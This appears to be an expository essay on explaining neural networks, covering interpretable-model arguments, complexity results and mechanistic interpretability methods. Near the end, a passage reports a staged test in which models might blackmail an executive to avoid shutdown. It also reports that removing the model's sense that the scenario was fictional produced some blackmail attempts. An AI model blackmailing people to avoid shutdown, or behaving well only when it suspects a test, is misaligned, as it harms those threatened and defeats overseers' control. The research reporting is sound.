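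Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations don't solve these problems because they can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Even an explanation that imitates the black box accurately may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and claimed that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Saliency masks may also fail to distinguish one class from another. In one of her examples, the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the evidence that it showed a flute.

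She therefore suggests that a rule could forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful applications.

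### Answers to Rudin

COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin herself says that it isn't a machine learning model, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it weren't proprietary. The example shows the drawbacks of secrecy and of using 130 factors when three rules would be enough.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is also narrower than her title suggests, since it mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and she hopes to build some interpretability into the models used there, so she doesn't hold that every neural network has to be a black box. Lipton worries about cases where accuracy and transparency do conflict. A transparent model may win doctors' trust in the short term, but a less transparent one might improve health care more. Wetzel and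 colleagues similarly note that reliability is often a more appropriate goal.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a simple model that imitates all of a complicated one, but not for every explanation of a single decision. The refused applicant's debt limit, for example, is an exact explanation. Rudin could fairly reply that the bank should then publish the two conditions and discard the network. This may not be possible for a larger model, which could have a short, exact explanation for each decision but no short equivalent of the whole model. Rudin makes this point herself about large logical models.

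Other critics doubt that choosing an interpretable model is enough. Sokol and Vogt consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model. The full title of *No silver bullet* (2023) states that interpretable models "must be explained". A small tree shows why they might need to be. Suppose the earlier lender, who refuses anyone with both late payments and high debt, or with both a new job and a low income, uses a tree that checks these facts in that order. An applicant has late payments, low debt, a new job and a low income. The tree tests all four facts, but only the last two caused the refusal, since the lender would have refused her whatever her payments and debt were. If she read her path through the tree as an explanation, she might waste effort on her late payments.

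This limitation is much smaller than the difficulty of reading a large network, because a person can find the two irrelevant tests in the tree by checking a few cases by hand.

Rudin's rule is easier to defend than the four-step argument because it only requires people to compare two models for the same task, not to conclude that neural networks are uninterpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer has to *prove* that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. This standard is hard to meet, since a bank that finds no accurate short rule list may have searched badly, and proving that none exists could be harder than building the network.

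## What complexity theory proves about explaining networks

The usual argument that neural networks are uninterpretable is informal and doesn't show how much harder they are to explain than other models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues looked for a mathematical counterpart. They chose some standard questions about a model's decisions and worked out how much computation it takes to answer them. For a given question, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the question takes less computation for the first class.

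Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these.
- coNP contains those where it can quickly check a counterexample, which shows that the answer is no.
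- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to NP problems.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as how many ways there are to make a logical formula true.

Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that NP-complete problems have no fast general method and that Σ₂ᵖ and #P are even harder. All the rankings below depend on these beliefs.

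### Three questions about a decision

Suppose a lender approves an applicant if at least two of three conditions hold: a high enough income, a low enough debt and a steady job. We write 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that doesn't. An applicant with (1, 1, 0) has no steady job, but the lender approves her. Barceló and colleagues ask three main questions about a case like this.

- **What is the smallest number of changes that flips the decision?** Here it is one. If her income were too low, her case would be (0, 1, 0), and the lender would refuse her.
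- **What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision?** The first two conditions are enough, because the lender approves her with or without a steady job. No single condition is enough.
- **If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive result?** With only the first condition fixed at 1, there are four possible cases. The lender refuses (1, 0, 0) and approves (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the answer is three.

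The first two questions match the two meanings of "cause" that differed for the applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 15. Both figures would have to change for her to be approved, but either one alone guaranteed the refusal.

A computer can answer all three questions about the two-of-three rule by listing its eight possible inputs. A rule with 100 conditions would have about 10³⁰ inputs, too many to list, so the computer would need a shortcut. Whether one exists depends on the type of model.

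| Question | Linear models | Tree-like models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The tree-like models are free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees but also allow branches to rejoin. The networks use ReLU activations. Networks are in a harder class than tree-like models on every row, and in a harder class than linear models on every row except the last.

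### Why networks come out harder

In a linear model, each condition adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions are. To reverse an approval, a computer can sort the conditions by how much flipping each one would lower the total, then flip them in order, starting with the largest reduction, until the total falls below the threshold. In a decision tree, the computer can go to each end point with the opposite decision and count the tests on the path that would need a different answer. A tree with 1,000 end points needs at most 1,000 counts.

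Neither shortcut works for networks in general, because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − *x* swaps 0 and 1. An engineer can combine such units to turn any logical formula into a network that is not much larger than the formula. A method that could quickly answer questions about every network would therefore also solve some notoriously hard problems.

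For example, someone could build a network that has one input for each junction on a road map and outputs 1 only if every road has a selected junction at one or both ends. If no junctions are selected at first, the minimum number of input changes needed to flip the output is the smallest number of junctions that covers all the roads. Finding this number is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues use this problem to prove their result about fewest changes.

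Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. There are a huge number of candidate sets, and even checking one is hard, because any untested way of filling in the other inputs might change the output.

### Linear models against trees

The table doesn't settle whether linear models or trees are more interpretable. The smallest sufficient set is easier to find for linear models, because a computer can again sort the conditions by importance. It can't do this for a tree, where the importance of one condition depends on the others.

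Counting is easier with trees, because their end points divide the cases into groups that don't overlap. Suppose a tree for the two-of-three rule tests income, then debt, then the job if necessary. An applicant with a high enough income can be approved at two end points. One covers both cases with low debt, and the other covers the single case with high debt and a steady job, for a total of three cases. A linear model has no such groups, and counting its approvals is like counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit.

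The last row of the table makes linear models look more similar to networks than they are. Counting is hard for a linear model only if its weights have many digits. If the weights are whole numbers that add up to 1,000, a computer can take the conditions one at a time and record how many combinations give each total. For 100 conditions, this takes about 100,000 additions. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for any linear model. Neither result holds for networks.

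### Shallow and deep networks

All these questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the classes in the table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, parameterised complexity, which treats one quantity in a problem as small and describes how the computation needed depends on it. The theory has a series of levels, and researchers assume each is harder than the one before.

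The question about fewest changes is no harder than the hardest problems in level 10 for networks with 6 layers, but at least as hard as any problem in level 11 for networks with 36 layers. More generally, there is provably a gap between networks with 3*t* + 3 layers and networks with 9*t* + 27 layers, for any whole number *t* of at least 1.

This is rather weak evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. It doesn't distinguish 6 layers from 12, covers only one question, and applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

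### One decision or every decision

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended the comparison from single decisions to whole models. A set of inputs is globally sufficient if knowing their values settles the decision in every possible case. For the two-of-three rule, only the full set of three conditions is globally sufficient, because each condition decides the outcome when exactly one of the other two holds.

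| Smallest sufficient set | For one decision | For every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | P | coNP-complete |
| Decision trees | NP-complete | P |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The problem becomes easier for trees and networks because a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, made up of the inputs that ever make a difference, whereas a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. A computer can therefore find the global set by checking the inputs one by one.

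Linear models become harder to explain when the question is whether a condition ever affects the decision. Suppose a model has three conditions with weights 6, 10 and 14, and a fourth with weight 1. The first three can add up to 16 but never to 18, so the fourth decides some cases if the total must reach 17 and none if it must reach 19. With a hundred weights, there may be no quick way to find out whether a small one ever matters.

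Linear models lose their advantage over networks on this question. But the question is a strange test of whether someone understands a linear model as a whole. A loan officer who sees weights of 6, 10, 14 and 1 knows that the fourth condition hardly matters, even if she can't say whether it ever changes the decision.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirement. A set of inputs only has to preserve decisions with at least a chosen probability, averaged over cases in a dataset. For any model that runs in polynomial time, including a network, a computer can then quickly find a set that would fall below that probability if any input were removed. It starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time for as long as the average stays high enough. The set it finds may not be the smallest possible.

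The same procedure can fail for a single decision, as the applicant with (1, 1, 0) shows. If all eight cases are equally likely, adding her lack of a steady job to the set lowers the chance of approval from 50% to 25%. Averaged over all applicants, however, knowing about the job raises the chance of matching the original decision from 50% to 62.5%. The 2026 paper proves that this kind of average never falls when an input is added. For networks, the single-decision version of the problem remains NP-hard even on a fixed dataset.

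These results weaken the ranking for global questions, but an average can hide the failures a regulator most wants to know about. A set of inputs that determines 95% of the decisions in a bank's records could still fail to determine the decisions for nearly everyone in a small group.

### Simple models that are hard to explain

Simple models can lose their advantage when they are combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles of trees or linear models fall into the same complexity classes as networks for finding the fewest changes and the smallest sufficient set. This holds even if every model in the ensemble is tiny, as long as the number of models is unlimited.

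The question about fewest changes is NP-complete even with only two linear models. Suppose one model requires a total of at least 50, the other requires a total of at most 50, and both must approve. Approval then requires amounts that add up to exactly 50, and finding such a combination is another classic hard problem.

Ensembles of trees are easier to explain when the number of trees is fixed, because a computer can then go through the combinations of end points in polynomial time and find the fewest changes. Three trees with 1,024 end points each have about a billion combinations, which is manageable, but 500 such trees have about 10¹⁵⁰⁵. Bassan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones. Ensembles of networks are no harder to explain than single networks, because a single network can compute the same function as a whole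 ensemble.

Even a single rule list can make decisions that are hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) proves that finding a minimal change that flips a rule list's decision is NP-hard, even if no rule has more than a few conditions. Many of its proofs start from the question of whether a model gives every possible case the same output. A computer can answer this for a decision tree by looking at its end points, but for rules it may have to search through a vast number of combinations. Researchers usually class rule lists as interpretable, but by this measure these lists are no better than networks.

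Ordyniak and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about networks. If changing only a few inputs can flip a decision, a computer can find them by trying every small change, whatever the model. With 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can easily run a small network that many times. This approach fails when the explanation is long. For example, an image of 784 black or white pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels to try.

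The kind of input also matters. Generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each input, are reputed to be easy to understand. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that, for these models, the fewest changes and the smallest sufficient sets are easy to compute if the curves are splines (smooth curves joined from pieces, each given by a simple formula). If a small neural network produces each curve and the inputs are continuous, finding the fewest changes is NP-complete. It is easy again if each input can take only a few values, such as five income bands.

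A person looking at a graph of the curve could miss its highest point, because the network could produce a narrow spike between two plotted points. The graph therefore doesn't guarantee that she has found the highest point, and the proof is about that guarantee.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider whether explanations should have to cover unrealistic cases. A lender's rule might treat a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job differently, but no applicant needs an explanation that covers that case. One remedy is to train a second model as a detector of unrealistic cases, so that explanations can ignore them. If the detector is a neural network, explaining a linear model or a tree falls into the same complexity classes as explaining a network on all three questions. The question about fewest changes becomes NP-complete even when a linear model is paired with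 a linear detector, but pairing a tree with a tree adds no such difficulty.

The original ranking therefore holds only if we accept explanations that involve people who could not exist. Still, the extra difficulty comes from the detector, and a loan officer can read the bank's tree as easily as before.

### A computer's effort and a person's understanding

Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about models, without claiming that the notion is the right definition. They count the agreement in the notion's favour, so citing the same agreement as independent evidence that the beliefs are true would be circular.

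Some later papers go further and call a model uninterpretable if its explanations are intractable to compute. By that standard, a single decision tree is uninterpretable when the task is to find the smallest sufficient set, and a linear model is uninterpretable when the task is counting. Few people would call either model uninterpretable in general, so the label makes sense only for a particular question.

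The proofs are also about the worst case in a class of networks. The nine-parameter loan network belongs to the class of multilayer networks, but anyone can find the change that would reverse one of its refusals. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built to encode puzzles, and even a large network trained on loan records may be much easier to explain. Solvers and network verification tools can sometimes answer such questions in practice, although the hardness proofs mean we shouldn't expect them to be fast every time.

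Finding an explanation and understanding it are different tasks. A computer might need a week to discover that an applicant would have been approved with one fewer late payment, but she would understand this in seconds, and the bank could confirm it by running the network once. A computer can quickly find a sufficient set for a linear model with 10,000 features, but a person would struggle to understand the set if it contained 6,000 of them. Experiments with volunteers measure how hard explanations are to understand, which the proofs do not address.

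They also leave out whether the inputs mean anything, so the credit model with three weights on unnamed mixtures counts as easy to explain.

The proofs show that, unless the standard assumptions are wrong, no method can quickly give exact answers to these questions for every network. A tool that always responds within a second must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer or answer an easier question. This matters for Miller's definition because a person who relies on such a tool may believe that something caused a decision when it didn't.

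The proofs also show that the difficulty depends on how a model combines its parts, not only on how many it has. A computer can quickly find the fewest input changes that would alter a tree's output, but perhaps cannot do so for an equally large network. But all the questions concern only inputs and outputs, so two networks that always give the same output for the same input have the same answers, even if researchers can make sense of the hidden units in only one of them.

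## Finding understandable parts inside a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a network, which the complexity proofs leave out. Nobody is going to understand a large network weight by weight, so these researchers look for other parts to describe it with. Ideally, a person can name what each part stands for, and only a few parts matter for any one decision. Finding such parts would make a network less opaque without removing any weights.

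### Why single units are poor parts

Units are the obvious parts to start with, because the network is already divided into them. But in a language model, one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, known as superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

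A layer with two units is enough to show how this works. The layer's activation is the list of its units' outputs for a piece of text. Suppose that the layer has three learned features, and that each one adds to the two outputs in its own proportions:

| Learned feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A recipe with a strength of 5 gives the activation (3, 4). Unit 1 responds to contracts and recipes, and unit 2 responds to French and recipes, so neither unit has a single meaning. Each row of the table has a single meaning and is a direction, a fixed pattern across all the units. The layer fits three directions into two units.

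This only works if legal language and French rarely occur together. A French contract with a legal strength of 3 and a French strength of 4 also gives (3, 4), the same values as a recipe, so the later layers could not distinguish the two. A network with thousands of units has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap, so such mix-ups matter less.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

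A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to recover these directions from activations alone. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activation *x* of one layer for each token. The autoencoder has a dictionary of *n* entries, and for each entry it calculates a strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

This is an ordinary unit that takes the numbers in *x* as its inputs. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from a bias *b* and the directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

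x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all these weights, constants and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths. The researchers choose the penalty's weight, λ. They also have to fix the length of the directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

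A recipe of strength 5 rebuilds the activation (3, 4) perfectly, and so does a mixture of legal language (3) and French (4). The recipe has a lower penalty because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. With λ = 1 and no bias, the sum of error and penalty is smallest for a recipe of strength 4.5, which has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. The penalty therefore makes the strengths slightly too small, and a French contract with this activation would be mistaken for a recipe.

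The entries have no names after training, so researchers label each one by reading the passages on which it is strongest and looking at which output tokens it makes more likely.

Suppose a layer has 4,000 units, nearly all of them active for every token, and researchers train a dictionary with a million entries, of which about 100 are active at a time. To learn what the layer represents for one token, a person can now read about 100 entries instead of 4,000 units, and each entry is more likely to have a meaning. But each entry is a direction made of 4,000 numbers, so the dictionary contains 4 billion numbers, and the weights used to calculate how strongly each entry is active add another 4 billion. The dictionary therefore reduces the number of parts involved in each decision while greatly increasing the total number.

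### Tracing one answer through a model

Knowing which learned features are active doesn't explain how they produced an answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to connect them. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and ordinary layers of units, which process each token separately. The researchers trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the ordinary layers. Its learned features can then stand in for the units.

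Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million learned features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a rebuilding error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. It contains the tokens of the prompt, the active learned features and the possible next tokens, with arrows showing the direct effect of one on another. The weight of an arrow is the strength of the learned feature it comes from, multiplied by a connection weight. The weights of the arrows into a learned feature add up to its total before the threshold, as the terms of a linear credit model add up to a risk. They add up this way because the researchers hold attention fixed at its values for that prompt. The graph also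 contains error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild, which have arrows going out but none coming in.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. They tried four pruning settings on one prompt, which asked for an acronym. "Completeness" here is roughly the share of influence on the nodes that comes from learned features and tokens still in the graph.

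| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is small enough to study in one sitting, but it omits a third of what the largest graph covers.

One example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph has two main routes. On one, learned features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which favours sums ending in 5. On the other, features for the two numbers' approximate sizes favour a total of around 92. The two routes together single out 95.

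To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of learned features inside the model and let it finish the calculation. When they suppressed the group for "ends in 6", the answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. When they suppressed "ends in 9", using the 6 twice would have given 92, but the model answered 91. The test confirms that the model computes the last digit by a separate route, but the researchers could not predict the exact output.

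Several causes can also contribute to the same output in parallel. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" made sports in general more likely, and the name favoured basketball in particular. Suppressing the group of parts behind either influence greatly reduced the probability of "basketball" but affected the other group much less. Ameisen and colleagues caution against requiring every part of an explanation to be necessary, because several mechanisms often contribute to the same output. The applicant with both a low income and a high debt shows why this is sensible.

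### How much of the model the graphs cover

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the whole 18-layer model with learned features in place of its units, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of their test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the rate could well be higher on ordinary text, but 50% is still low for a model meant to replace the original.

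For an individual graph, they correct every error so that the outputs match exactly. They built this match in, so it is not evidence for the graph. The share of the influence on the answer that they could trace back to the prompt is more useful. In one graph for the 18-layer model, this share was 61%, and the other 39% started at error nodes.

They also tested the arrows more generally by switching features off in the real model. The influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. Predictions about the next layer were reasonably good, but the errors grew over several layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

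For some prompts, the graphs explain almost nothing. The model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose (B) because of a learned feature for text after "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct date, because that depended on attention, which the method holds fixed.

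Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs by explaining it through pairs of learned features. The OpenAI researchers who developed the next method consider this progress, but object that the results are usually still complicated because many attention heads (the separate units of attention in a layer) carry out the computation together.

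### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network itself instead of training a second one to describe it. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A unit with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated concepts.

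They wrote twenty simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. They did this by fixing every other part at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the input. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well.

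One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has twelve nodes and nine connections:

- One unit in the first layer is positive for any opening quotation mark.
- Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first of these units to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the other.
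- A positive value produces a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This is a complete account of how the model performs the task, down to individual weights. The researchers checked their descriptions by altering the activations, whereas "ability to repay" in the nine-parameter loan network was only a guess at what a hidden unit meant. The models could still do their tasks when the researchers fixed every node outside the circuits at its average, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuits.

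The researchers tested their understanding harder on a second circuit, which decides whether to close one list or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would wrongly close a nested list with one bracket. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the model they studied to make mistakes by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, because they used their explanation of it to predict mistakes that nobody had seen.

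Gao and colleagues interpreted only three of the circuits by hand, and they chose those three because the circuits looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day. Some of the parts also do things outside the task. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections. The researchers think they could have found the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit.

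*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights rather than circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Sparse training thus gives some parameters the intuitive meaning that decomposability requires.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues say it will not be feasible to build or fully interpret the most capable models this way. They haven't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the number Mistral Large 4 uses for a single token.

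They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This worked less well on a second task, and they call the results preliminary.

### Swapping an unspoken step

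Many decisions involve intermediate conclusions that never appear in the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for these in much larger models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token of text, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers measure how a small change to this list, *h*, at a given layer affects the list at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. They then multiply *h* by *J* and apply the model's final step for turning numbers into words, which ranks the words that *h* tends to make the model produce. Because *J* is an average over many prompts, the ranking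 reflects what the model could say in many contexts, not just its next word in this one.

To complete one prompt, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

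They repeated this on fifty questions with a known intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. With these swaps we can answer the kind of contrastive question Miller describes, such as why the model said 8 rather than 6. It said 8 because it represented a spider rather than an ant.

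Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

They also found the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each average into a part made of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation but had most of the causal effect. Swapping it changed 61% of the answers, while swapping the remainder changed 28%, or 6% when they stopped the remainder from acting through the word directions.

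A word can also appear in the lens without causing the model's output. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the task was to name a famous author in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish after the swap. An auditor who read only the list of words would have given the same explanation for both tasks and been wrong about the continuation.

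### Causes the lens leaves out

The lens covers a small part of what goes on in a model. About 25 word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. To test what depends on them, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected classifying the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage. The lens is thus more likely to reveal the cause of an answer that needs an intermediate conclusion than of one the model can give directly.

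Removing these directions hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems less when it could write out its steps. This suggests that the written steps help produce the answer, even if they can leave out a cause of it.

The method has also helped explain why Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged test. In the test, an AI assistant finds out that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Signs that the scenario was artificial were therefore one cause of its good behaviour. They can't have been the only one, because the model still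 declined in the other 167 runs, often giving ethical reasons.

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to express. Its output in the first third of the layers is mostly noise. There are also more word directions than numbers in *h*, so there is more than one way to split an activation into them. The researchers choose a split that uses few words, which is the same preference that favored the recipe over the French contract.

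### What an explanation has to get right

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out four conditions for explanations in this field. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, give the causal steps from input to output, and make claims that an experiment could disprove. The bracket circuit does well on all four, while a heat map that merely looks sensible would fail the last two.

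They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is close to what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also match the model's, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The clerk who relied on paper forms achieved only behavioural faithfulness.

Matching the intermediate results is a much better test, though it may not be enough. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could rebuild every activation perfectly on its training text and still work differently from the model on unusual inputs. In their example, which uses a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of their method that treats each layer separately found a chain of seven learned features for Copenhagen, whereas the cross-layer version merged these into one early step. The merged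 graph is easier to read, but if the model really does build up the concept in stages, the graph gets the model's causal structure wrong. Gao and colleagues similarly object that circuits built from such dictionaries of learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of parts.

That choice is not unique, because training a dictionary starts from random numbers and its objective can have several solutions that are about equally good. One run might produce an entry for French and an entry for legal language, while another produces "French contracts" and "other French". The dictionary's size also affects how specialised its entries are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no learned feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had even more specialised entries. The researchers deal with this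 by grouping related entries by hand. That is reasonable when the entries do the same job in the case being studied, but the groups then depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

Two different descriptions of a network can both be correct, just as a map of a city by district and a map by postcode can be. Disagreement between explanations about the steps of the computation is a more serious problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, cites a 2024 case in which two explanations of the same model both seemed valid. It proposes choosing between such explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, and finds that current methods, including sparse autoencoders, often neglect simplicity and unification (covering many cases with the same principles). If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, researchers can try it, and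 the criteria help when experiments don't settle the choice.

Labels can also be wrong, because a name based on a few dozen passages may describe only part of what a learned feature responds to. In their work on arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues thought an entry for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They could discover the mistake because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a learned feature for "harmful request" would be much harder to notice.

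Intervention only partly solves this problem. If suppressing "6 plus 9" changes the last digit of 36 + 59, the entry affects that answer, but the wrong label would have predicted the same change. Telling the labels apart requires a case where they predict different results, such as 7 + 8, whose sum also ends in 5.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this work depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the work is hopeless without it. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply, much as Lillicrap and Kording suspected. The success with quotation marks is weak evidence for either view, because a programmer could have written that algorithm in one line.

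### Which decisions people can now explain

The best version of the argument against neural networks was that people can't understand a decision when too many meaningless parts contribute to it. For some decisions, researchers have now replaced those parts with fewer, more meaningful ones, though some replacements are much more complete than others.

A person can give the full cause of a small sparse model's choice between two quotation marks. She can name the main routes that led to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 and show that they matter, but she can't account for everything that contributed. For many two-step questions, she can name one intermediate cause of Sonnet 4.5's answer, which may be all that a contrastive question requires. She can't say why Haiku refused the scrambled request for malware, except that learned features connected with refusal eventually became active.

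By Miller's definition, these networks are interpretable to some degree, and the degree differs from one decision to the next. It can also rise without any change to the network's weights, as it did when researchers built a dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This understanding takes a lot of work and computing, though, and mostly belongs to specialists. A dictionary must first be trained. Ameisen and colleagues also found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method could do all the grouping they needed. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and takes considerable time to understand. Free software such as *circuit-tracer* now builds and tests these graphs for models that already have transcoders, but researchers still have to interpret them. The Jacobian lens takes far less work and computing, since it needs only one table of numbers per layer, and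 the explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

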